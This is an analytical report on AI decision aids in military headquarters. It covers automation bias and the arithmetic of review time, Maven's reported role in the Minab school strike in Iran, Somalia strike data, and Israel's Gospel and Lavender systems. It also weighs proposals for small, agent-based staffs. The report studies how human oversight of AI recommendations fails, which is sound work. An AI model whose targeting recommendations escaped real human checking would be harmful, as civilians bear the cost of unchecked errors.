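Human reviewers can also miss more errors when the number of recommendations grows, even if the software becomes more accurate. In an invented example, a headquarters reviews 100 recommendations a day, of which 10 percent are wrong, and its officers catch 80 percent of the errors, missing 2 a day. Better software then produces 1,000 recommendations a day, of which only 3 percent are wrong. The officers have less time for each one and see errors less often, so they catch only half the errors and miss 15 a day.

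| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 15 |
| Errors that pass | 2 | 15 |
| Errors that pass, as a share of all recommendations | 2% | 1.5% |

If N is the number of recommendations, w the share that are wrong and c the share of errors that officers catch, the number that pass is:

E = N × w × (1 − c)

The error rate has fallen by a quarter, so the headquarters could truthfully report that its process is more accurate. But the headquarters now makes 15 mistakes a day instead of 2. To get back to 2, the officers would have to catch 28 of the software's 30 daily errors, or 93 percent. If they still caught half, the software's error rate would have to fall to 0.4 percent.

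Even 50 percent may overestimate the catch rate. If the officers used to spend two minutes on each recommendation and got no extra time, they would now have 12 seconds.

The new arrangement produces more errors, but it also produces 970 correct recommendations instead of 90, so it isn't necessarily worse. The headquarters may gladly accept the extra errors if each one means a shell in an empty field. But if an error means a strike on a family's house, 13 more a day do serious harm that the lower error rate doesn't offset.

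### What would an unaided staff have done?

A fair comparison sets an officer who uses AI against real staffs working without it, rather than an ideal officer who is rested, has time and knows everything relevant. Real staffs are often tired and overloaded, and their judgement suffers even without AI. In the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, fewer than half of the plans people made were viable. A staff can also anchor on the commander's first idea, which may be harder to challenge than a computer's output.

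People can also go wrong by trusting a machine too little. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point to the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 while fighting Iranian ships, killing nearly 300 people. Its Aegis combat system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military one.

Avoiding automation bias doesn't always improve results, either. The cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in practice. If an aid were right 95 percent of the time, a cadet who always followed it would copy all its mistakes but still do much better than one who always ignored it. The West Point experiment couldn't show this benefit because its advice was right only about half the time. In some situations, people can't realistically do the work alone. Hawley accepts, despite the criticism of Patriot, that defence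 against a large missile attack needs a high level of automation.

Whether AI reduces errors also depends on how many decisions the headquarters would have made without it. Suppose an unaided staff would make five errors per 100 targets, while the new software in the example would lead to 15 errors across 1,000 targets. If the staff would have handled all 1,000 targets anyway, it would have made 50 errors, and the software would cut that number to 15. If it would have handled only 100, it would have made five errors, and the software would triple that number. Advocates of AI tend to have the first situation in mind and critics the second.

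The evidence supports the claim that AI causes particular kinds of mistake, but it doesn't show that staffs with AI make more mistakes than staffs without it on the same work. A direct test, which none of the studies here ran, would give two similar staffs the same problem after a night without sleep, let only one of them use AI, and count the bad decisions each approved.

### Remedies and their cost in time

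None of these studies measured how much time a remedy takes, so the time estimates below use illustrative figures. They assume, as earlier, that a plan takes 19 minutes by hand and about nine with software, eight of them spent checking, and that an officer needs two minutes to check a target.

The most direct protection against anchoring is to make a judgement before seeing the machine's answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Wilcox and Metcalf also want planners to think about a problem before putting it to an AI system. The aircraft experiments can't confirm that this helps, because every participant judged first.

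The added time depends on how much officers have to do before they see the software's output. If they drafted a whole plan by hand first, the job would take 28 minutes, longer than without the software. If they spent five minutes listing the main constraints and sketching one option, it would take 14 minutes, which gives up half of the ten minutes the software saves. But a team that had listed its resources first might have noticed at once that Donovan's plan exceeded them. For targets, a 20-second look before the recommendation appears would reduce an officer's output from 30 an hour to about 26.

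Showing people how uncertain the software is takes almost no time, but they may respond badly to the information. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested this in an online fact-checking experiment. People made less effort when the AI looked confident, yet still gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The best policy in the experiment let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, together with its prediction.

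A headquarters shouldn't copy that policy for strikes, where a confident error can kill people, as the Tornado case shows: the aircraft met every criterion for a missile. But officers could use the software's confidence to decide how long to check each target. If 80 of 100 targets are clear and 20 are doubtful, officers could spend one minute on each clear target and six on each doubtful one. That takes 200 minutes, the same as spending two minutes on every target. This helps only if the software is wrong more often when its confidence is low, which the headquarters would have to test with its own data.

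Planted errors are deliberately wrong recommendations that test whether officers are still checking. The evidence that they work is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This suggests that people check more carefully if they sometimes find errors, but the review doesn't show that planted errors have the same effect.

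Planting 20 errors among 1,000 recommendations would use 40 minutes of checking time, about 2 percent of the total. This might keep officers alert, but it would measure their performance only roughly. If they caught 10 of the 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. If they caught half of 100 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 40 to 60 percent, but checking those errors would take more than three hours. The headquarters would also need a reliable way to stop a planted target from reaching a unit that could fire at it, so exercises are the safer place to start.

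Training without the tool can help staff keep their skills. If a staff made one plan in ten by hand, the average time per plan would rise only from nine minutes to ten. But practice helps only if it is hard enough. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that operators still made similar mistakes in later tests, particularly in situations they hadn't trained for. Hawley blames courses that were too short and relied on rote drills, and a personnel system that moved people on before they became proficient. In 2005 and 2006, the U.S. Army Research Laboratory also found that crews in one Patriot unit completed the training events without reaching the performance objectives.

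A headquarters should therefore test what its officers can do rather than count their training hours. One way is to switch the software off without warning during an exercise. Officers who have lost the skill of planning by hand will struggle to plan the next move, and those who have lost situation awareness won't know where their own bridging trucks are.

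## What happened when AI-supported targeting was used in war?

War tests a headquarters harder than any exercise, but it provides worse evidence about the effects of AI. Researchers can't compare the same battle with and without the software, and armed forces rarely disclose which strikes they planned with the help of AI. The public record consists mostly of casualty counts, leaks and a few official statements about American strikes in Iran and Somalia and Israeli strikes in Gaza.

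### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, U.S. forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, an average of one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

CSIS doesn't explain what it compared this figure with, or how much of the increase Maven caused. The number of targets a force can hit in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles it has nearby and how long it had to prepare. The preparation was probably extensive, since Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a list of fixed targets that the United States has compiled over decades and U.S. Central Command maintains. Officers could have reviewed many of these targets long before the war, so the 86 seconds doesn't measure how long anyone spent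 considering a target.

Maven's contribution is only partly clear. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven generated courses of action for the units carrying out the strikes, in addition to its usual work of combining data and matching units to targets. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, which runs inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

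A count of targets struck also doesn't show whether they were the right targets. The White House said they were all legitimate military targets, but news organisations documented destroyed civilian buildings.

### The school at Minab

One of the buildings hit that day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It stood less than 100 yards (about 90 metres) from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites satellite images showing that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

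Iranian state media announced at 10:15 that morning that schools were closing, and parents set out to collect their children. The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but one father said he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door when a missile hit. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles struck the school. An Associated Press analysis of satellite images, which The Philadelphia Inquirer published in July, found damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

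The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and Minab's prosecutor counted 156. Earlier reports gave higher figures of at least 165 (Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026), at least 168 (Livingstone's article) and at least 175 (The Intercept's *Pentagon Report*, 2026). The UN figure is probably the best, since it is among the latest and comes from investigators independent of both governments.

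The U.S. government has officially established very little about the school strike. President Trump at first accused Iran of hitting the school, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, and two officials told The Intercept that its preliminary findings held the United States responsible. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a U.S. attack. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reported that the military still had not formally accepted responsibility in late September. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and one asked again in October. By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

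The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) says the mission concluded that U.S. forces had targeted the school building itself and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base. This conclusion is consistent with the leaked accounts, in which the building was on the target list under an outdated description, because U.S. forces could have targeted the building without knowing it was being used as a school. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no answer.

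### What officials told Bloomberg

The most detailed account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). It relied on people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. Military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. The Russian daily Vedomosti (2026), reporting on the same investigation, adds that the satellite images were out of date.

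Other reporting suggests why the record was wrong. The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. CNN's sources said officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

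In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that a common human error was more likely. Semafor's sources, including former military leaders, also blamed people, because the IRGC compound would have been selected as a target in advance and military lawyers could have reviewed it. These accounts are easier to reconcile with Bloomberg's than the headlines suggest, since people let the record go out of date and Maven then repeated the mistake in a recommendation.

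If Bloomberg's sources are right, automation bias caused harm at this point. Maven took the site's description from the database, so its recommendation was no evidence that the description was correct. An officer who sees the site both in the database and on Maven's list may still think that two sources agree.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. He is probably right, and Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision. But having a person decide would not necessarily have prevented a mistake, because someone relying on a seven-year-old image could approve the strike in good faith.

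### Would a slower review have caught the mistake?

More time would not have helped reviewers if they had only reread the same record. Several earlier reviews had left the entry uncorrected, apparently without any pressure from Maven. The target also did not require haste, because it was a building and could not move. Semafor's sources said that people would normally review such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

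A review that used newer information would very likely have caught the error, because the wall was visible from space and the 2019 note existed. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, says in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* that nobody checked whether the site was still a military target or had civilians in it.

If, for illustration, an analyst needed two hours per target for that sort of checking, to find a recent image of the site and search public sources about it, a thousand targets would take 2,000 hours. Working eight hours a day, forty people could finish in just over six days, while nine people would need about 28. Bryant's old centre had forty staff in January 2025 and nine at the end of that year, according to The Intercept. The centre did more than check target lists, so the comparison only shows the scale of the problem.

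Some checks need hardly any labour. A simple program could list every target whose newest image is more than a year old and hold those strikes until someone has checked the target again. If Minab's image was seven years old, such a rule would have stopped the strike without any AI, unless commanders waived it. The warnings that CNN's sources described suggest that they might have done so.

The order of events suggests that the Pentagon removed people before software could do their checks. The centre lost most of its staff during 2025. In July 2026, five months after the strike, it was still developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, and Maven gained new functions for questioning old intelligence only after Minab. This does not show that the Pentagon cut the specialists because it expected Maven to replace them. The decisions to cut staff and to produce target lists faster may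 have been separate, but together they gave a smaller staff more to check.

### What Central Command changed

The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or a civilian use. Central Command has added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

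It makes sense to use AI to check for errors that AI helped to spread, because software can compare a thousand database entries with recent images and public maps overnight, which no small staff could do. The public information matters most, because a check that used only the old database would repeat its mistakes.

The changes also have limits. Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a person still has to fix the entry or the same mistake may come back in the next list. Staff also have to resolve each flag, which would take 30 hours if the software flagged 60 targets in 1,000 and each took half an hour. Most flags would probably be false alarms, and tired officers might start to dismiss them. Planting errors in a practice list, such as known schools and clinics, would show how many get through, but Central Command has published no such test. Some defence officials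 and outside experts still worry that old intelligence could cause another such strike.

### Somalia, before and after Maven

Minab is a single case, chosen because it was so horrific. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, has studied many more strikes in Somalia. Its study, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), compares the two years before Maven reached a base there in December 2017 with the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike and the changes, which are calculated from those figures.

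| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged U.S. strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the extra deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and the other 19 from more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. With so few strikes in the earlier period, a gap of about this size would appear roughly one time in four even if the risk hadn't changed.

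Software meant to find more targets faster would be expected to lead to more strikes, but the rules for strikes also changed. In 2017 the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened the rules, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and The Intercept (2019) noted that other government agencies now vetted fewer of them.

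The rules are a more likely explanation than Maven for the initial surge, which began in April 2017, before Maven arrived. *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*, published by Space Daily, reports that Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the declaration and 47 in 2018. The rate barely changed after Maven arrived, from about 3.8 strikes a month between April and December 2017 to 3.9 a month in 2018. Maven could still have contributed to a later increase, or changed which people the strikes hit.

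A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes conducted without it under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm, is sound, though the data don't show that it increased harm either. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but its quoted reply contains no figures.

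Early versions of the software were inaccurate. In her book on Maven, the journalist Katrina Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 percent, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. Maven identified objects with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data reported in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Those figures are old and have little bearing on Minab, where the reported problem was an outdated record.

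Accurate detection can cause harm too. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home. The U.S. military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is telling the truth, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but the detection gave the commander another decision to make in the middle of a raid, and the commander mistakenly called in an attack on farm labourers.

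### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed claims about how long people spend checking machine-generated targets concern Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported them in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with unnamed intelligence officers.

Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. *A mass assassination factory* (Abraham, 2023) quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, as saying that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 in one day, half of which the military attacked. Like the figures for the first day in Iran, these measure output, and Kochavi gave no error rate.

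The Lavender system uses surveillance data to rate how likely each person is to belong to an armed group. Six officers told Abraham (*Lavender*, 2024) that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man. The military had approved this use of the system after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent correct.

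Ten officers spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 21 hours per officer. At 20 minutes per name, each officer would need more than 1,200 hours, or about 150 eight-hour shifts. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants. Checking that a person is male would catch hardly any of these mistakes, because a man wrongly marked as a militant would pass. Not everyone Lavender marked was attacked, so these figures can't be used to calculate the number of wrongful deaths.

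The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to confirm that it is lawful to attack. Its account conflicts with the officers' account over what the software did. The two conflict less over the checks, because the military described what analysts are required to do and the officers described what they said happened. Outsiders can't verify the officers' figure of 20 seconds without the military's records, but the officers had little to gain from describing their own work as careless, and several gave similar accounts.

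### Is a person's approval enough?

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the U.S. Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports. They were concerned that people have less time to intervene as AI identifies and recommends more of the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This concern applies both to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves and to systems such as Maven, whose defenders point out that a human commander decides on every strike.

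The Lavender accounts, if accurate, support the witnesses almost exactly, because an officer approved each target but did not have, or did not take, the time to examine it. Minab supports them for a different reason, because there had been years to check the school's file, but the people who approved the strike apparently relied on a record that nobody had corrected. Congress could require a minimum review time, which might have helped in a case like Lavender's, but for a case like Minab's it would need to limit how old the information behind a strike can be.

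## Should headquarters become smaller or be organised differently?

Some reformers want to rebuild headquarters around AI agents, with far fewer people. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) argue in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* that traditional staffs have become too large and too slow to adapt. They add that Chinese doctrine aims to paralyse an enemy by attacking the networks it uses to make decisions, so a large headquarters would be an early target and slow to react. They think a small staff directing agents could produce workable options fast enough to make up for having fewer forces.

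### Three staffs built around agents

Suppose the division has crossed the river and must now defend the far bank. Jensen and Strohmeyer offer three ways to organise its staff, each based on a sociologist's theory.

The Networked Staff keeps the familiar sections but gives each one fewer people and its own AI agent. The intelligence agent works out where the enemy might attack and passes this to the artillery agent, which picks areas to shell and checks them against the ammunition in stock. Officers review the results before the commander sees them. The idea comes from Bruno Latour, who saw knowledge as the product of networks of people and things. The design depends heavily on the links between agents, and human review may slow it down. Its seven functions make 21 pairs of agents whose plans might conflict, and there is no clear authority to settle the conflicts.

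The Relational Staff, inspired by Harrison White's work on social networks, replaces the sections with clusters of agents. Each cluster produces a complete plan within seconds. One might plan to channel the attackers into artillery fire, while another plans to strike them before they are ready. A "switcher", probably the commander, compares the plans and chooses. This design needs the fewest people. But a commander without enough experience won't know what to ask the agents, and the enemy could try to kill, deceive or blackmail the few people who can do the job.

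The competing plans may also differ less than they appear to. If both clusters use the same model, both may overlook the same ford. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same models and loses the variety of views that would show what those models miss.

The Adaptive Staff organises people around planning, carrying out the plan and assessing the results. A small staff plans the defence with a planning agent. Operations agents then adjust the plan as fuel runs down or the enemy moves, and their changes feed back into the planning. The approach draws on Andrew Abbott's work on how professions evolve. It needs more people than the Relational Staff and fewer than the Networked Staff. Officers risk being overwhelmed by revisions, or waiting for one more update when they should act.

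### Scoring the designs with language models

To compare the designs, Jensen and Strohmeyer loaded more than 200 texts into Donovan, the Scale AI system that the War College teams also used. The texts covered the three sociologists, the history of staffs, and American and Chinese doctrine. They also used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help develop the designs, to list their strengths and weaknesses, and to score them in three scenarios in which China attacks Taiwan. Experienced officers discussed the output in three workshops of about ten people each.

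| Scenario | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Strikes on military targets | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing on Taiwan | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The Adaptive Staff did best in the modelling because it could keep changing its plan under attack and did not give China a single set of important targets. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) also stresses that this design keeps people in the loop through continuous feedback.

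The Relational Staff came first in the landing, where the defenders must coordinate many kinds of force, although the CSIS report's key findings suggest that the Adaptive Staff won every scenario. Jensen and Strohmeyer also think human switchers might be safer early in a blockade, when a local mistake could start a wider war. The three Adaptive scores average 4.23, not 4.39, so at least one published figure appears to be wrong. The Adaptive Staff leads overall with either average. If the other two scenarios were weighted equally, the landing would need about two-thirds of the total weight before the Relational Staff overtook it.

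A bigger weakness is that nobody ran a headquarters organised in any of these ways. Each design received 90 scores, and the differences between designs were statistically significant, but repeated scoring by the same three models only shows more precisely how those models tend to answer. The models had also helped to write the designs they scored. They did not score a traditional staff, so the exercise can't support the report's finding that small staffs consistently produce more viable options faster than large ones. Jensen and Strohmeyer themselves call the results "only illustrative".

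Jensen and Strohmeyer disclose in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded the study. Strohmeyer is director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, an AI vendor, and previously ran experiments for the same Pentagon office. These interests are a reason to want evidence from people with less at stake, though they don't make the argument wrong. The study's most useful recommendation is a series of wargames between competing staff designs, with outside evaluators.

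### Fewer people producing information

Richards and Arrington take a middle position. They would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information but leave largely intact the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. They start with the running estimate because large staffs spend so much time turning streams of reports into estimates.

In the logistics section at the river, software could track the fuel in 400 vehicles and warn that the lead brigade will run short by noon. An officer would still have to check whether the brigade's report is accurate, persuade the operations section to let fuel trucks use the bridge ahead of tanks, and tell the commander how the delay will affect the operation. The section might need fewer people to track fuel, but about as many to negotiate access to the bridge.

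The two kinds of work are not always easy to separate. An officer who compiles an estimate by hand learns which figures are doubtful, and may need that knowledge when another section challenges the estimate. If software does the compiling, the officer has to get that knowledge some other way, so the manpower saving will be smaller than the hours previously spent typing.

Canter uses a Pentagon project to show what else makes staff work hard to automate. The project was meant to merge operational and intelligence reports in a new decision-support tool, but it failed at each of the five stages into which Canter divides staff work.

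| Stage | What went wrong | How software could help with such work |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A senior official signed the memo days before leaving and named nobody to contact | Start predictable tasks on time and ask for missing details |
| Assignment | The task went to several wrong offices and was weeks late | Send it to the right office |
| Analysis | The idea was new and needed original, sceptical thought | Criticise a plan after an officer has framed the problem |
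| Deliverable | The plan relied on technology that did not exist | Draft documents and adapt them to the reader |
| Implementation | No permanent body oversaw progress | Collect updates into a status report |

Canter expects software to outperform people at assignment, but considers analysis the riskiest stage to automate. Responsibility is hard to automate because a person has to own the task, and software can't make other people care whether the task succeeds. Canter thinks automation would have improved parts of this project but not its outcome. Sending a bad idea quickly to someone who can reject it would still save a good deal of work.

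Canter also sees a possible benefit in software that skips an office when waiting for its advice would do more harm than going without it. Canter prefers older, rule-based software for this, whose rules people write and can trace. But the skipped office may be the one that would have found the mistake. The specialists in civilian harm who never assessed the school at Minab worked in an office of that kind.

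Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to test their proposal by trying different AI-enabled staff designs in one headquarters. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* recommends that every major wargame that uses AI compare staffs with and without agents. This would also be a useful check, and it is encouraging that a vendor proposes it, since its own products might do badly.

A headquarters that adds software and cuts its staff at the same time can't tell which change caused the result, so the pilot would need to test the two separately. The Pentagon could give the same problem to two large staffs and two small ones, with one of each size using AI agents. Halfway through, the umpires could cut the network and remove a section chief. There may not be much time for this. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*,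 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, has told the Army to put AI into command and control at theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027.

### Are agents good enough to reorganise around?

Wilcox and Metcalf say that AI agents do not yet justify a major reorganisation. In experiments with officers from U.S. Army North, language models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or retain information over long periods. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that an agent built on such a model would have to carry out a series of tasks that the model can't reliably do even one at a time.

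An AI agent's errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the plan, it will complete ten steps correctly only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, the figure rises to about 90 percent. Agents that check and correct their own work can do better.

AI models have also improved a great deal since those experiments. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In 2023 the best models had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert four minutes. By August 2026 the figure had passed 16 hours, the longest that METR can measure reliably. But performance was uneven. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

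The technical part of Wilcox and Metcalf's case is therefore much weaker than it was. Their other argument doesn't depend on the model's ability. They say that staff officers must "own" the problem, because a person will brief the plan and live with the consequences, and that a commander can't direct a process that moves too fast to understand. If the software starts to erode the staff's understanding, they want the staff to stop and work without it. A small staff could follow this rule if it has enough people to do the work by hand.

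The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes U.S. military AI as mostly narrow aids for processing data. It found that these aids greatly increased the speed and scale of airstrikes in Iran, but brought no strategic success and did not change how America fights. Supporters of reorganisation could argue that new software in an old structure mostly speeds up the old work. Carnegie's finding neither confirms this nor rules it out, because it doesn't compare differently organised headquarters.

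### Small headquarters and spare people

A smaller headquarters, with fewer radios and computers, should be harder to find, although AI agents that constantly exchange data with distant servers could cancel out some of the gain.

A staff can also become too small. Keeping one officer on duty around the clock for each of the Networked Staff's seven functions takes 21 people in eight-hour shifts, or 14 in twelve-hour shifts. Neither figure includes replacements for officers who are ill, wounded or dead. Richards and Arrington warn that a small staff may not be able to cope if it loses a section chief in a crisis or if its network links break.

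One solution is to use some of the staff saved to run a second headquarters. Suppose an enemy has a 50 percent chance of destroying a headquarters of 60 people during a battle, but only a 20 percent chance of destroying one of 21.

| Arrangement | People | Chance of losing every post |
|---|---|---|
| One large post | 60 | 50% |
| One small post | 21 | 20% |
| Two small posts, each able to take over | 42 | 4% |

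Two small posts would still need 30 percent fewer people than the large one, and the division would be far less likely to lose all of its staff at once. But it would have a 36 percent chance of losing at least one post, so it would lose some people more often than with a single small post. The 4 percent chance of losing both assumes that finding one post doesn't help the enemy find the other, but it probably will if both use the same equipment and communicate constantly.

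Extra staff in the same tent help if the software fails, but not much if a missile hits the tent. If 21 people had to do the work of 60 by hand, a plan that used to take two days would take nearly six. The commander would have to plan less or accept rougher plans, and the staff should practise both before a war.

Running the agents on local computers would reduce dependence on networks. Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend this, and Nichols wants units to control their own models. Nichols runs dozens of agents at home on six graphics cards and a stack of small desktop computers, so the equipment need not fill a room. But jamming could still cut local agents off from new reports by units outside, and a strike on the post could destroy the agents along with the staff.

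### How many subordinates can one commander have?

Smaller staffs could also change the levels of command above and below them. If AI helps each commander direct more units, the army needs fewer headquarters.

A division with 64 companies needs 21 headquarters if every commander has four direct subordinates: 16 battalion headquarters, four brigade headquarters and the division headquarters. If every commander has eight, it needs only the division headquarters and eight below it, which removes one level. Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, each headquarters uses a third of the time available and leaves the rest to its subordinates. With one fewer level, an order due to take effect in 72 hours would leave the companies 32 hours to prepare instead of about 21.

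A commander with more subordinates has more conflicts to settle. Four subordinates form six pairs that might need the same road or artillery, and eight form 28. Software can detect that two brigades want the same bridge at 04:00 and suggest a timetable, but if both have good reasons, the commander still has to decide which gets priority. Eight is also more than the three to six subordinates that Ian Hamilton recommended. AI may raise the number a commander can manage, but probably more where subordinates mostly need information than where they compete for the same resources.

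Nichols would go further and put dozens of agents under a single human commander, who would give them an intent and be responsible for the risk. The agents in Nichols's home try to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do, so a mistake costs money. In a headquarters, the number of agents an officer can supervise depends on how much checking they need. If 30 agents each produce one recommendation an hour and each recommendation takes four minutes to check, the officer has two hours of checking to do every hour. An officer who did nothing else could supervise at most 15 agents.

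Nichols suggests certifying agents for particular tasks, much as armies certify people. Officers could then check proven tasks less often. But the failure at a ten-second task shows that each certificate should be narrow, because an agent that plans a good route for tanks may still be unable to count the trucks.

### Where would future commanders learn?

Junior officers often maintain running estimates, and they learn from doing so. A captain who has tracked fuel through several exercises knows how long a convoy takes, and can use that knowledge years later to recognise an impossible schedule. Wilcox and Metcalf warn that routinely handing such thinking to machines could erode the judgement that officers build over a career.

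Suppose a headquarters has 12 captains who maintain estimates, and the army will need three of them to run staff sections ten years later. If software cuts the 12 posts to four, the army would have to choose three from only four candidates, who would have spent those years mostly checking the software's estimates. The headquarters would save eight posts immediately, but the cost of having fewer candidates with less practice would come a decade later and probably fall on another organisation's budget.

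This problem is especially awkward for the Relational Staff, which removes the most junior work and relies most on experienced judgement at the top. Jensen and Strohmeyer want to teach officers data analysis and create a fast-track qualification for "AI facilitators". Those skills would help, but officers would still need experience of practical problems, such as a convoy getting stuck.

An army could keep some of the eight posts explicitly for training and have the captains write estimates before they see the software's version. That would give up part of the saving, but the captains would also do useful work. Canter cites research in which the efficiency gains from AI went mainly to less skilled and experienced workers. If that holds in a headquarters, removing the junior officers would remove the people the software helps most.

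### Will commanders delegate more or interfere more?

Moltke warned commanders against taking over other people's tasks at a time when distance made constant interference difficult. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces mission command partly to this limit, since nineteenth-century armies spread out and moved too fast for one general to control. Modern networks remove much of this obstacle, and AI reduces another, the need for a large staff to make sense of everything that subordinates report.

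Yet the same tools can help a subordinate act alone, depending on who receives their alerts. Suppose software detects that shelling has closed the planned crossing site and that another site, four kilometres south, is clear. If the alert goes to the brigade commander, who knows that the division needs the far bank by dawn, the brigade can move at once. If it goes only to the division commander, the division may order the move and even choose which battalion leads it.

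Which of these happens depends partly on settings that look technical, such as who receives an alert, who can watch a platoon's drone video and who has permission to send an order. Commanders should choose these settings deliberately, because the highest headquarters is more likely to intervene if it can see everything by default.

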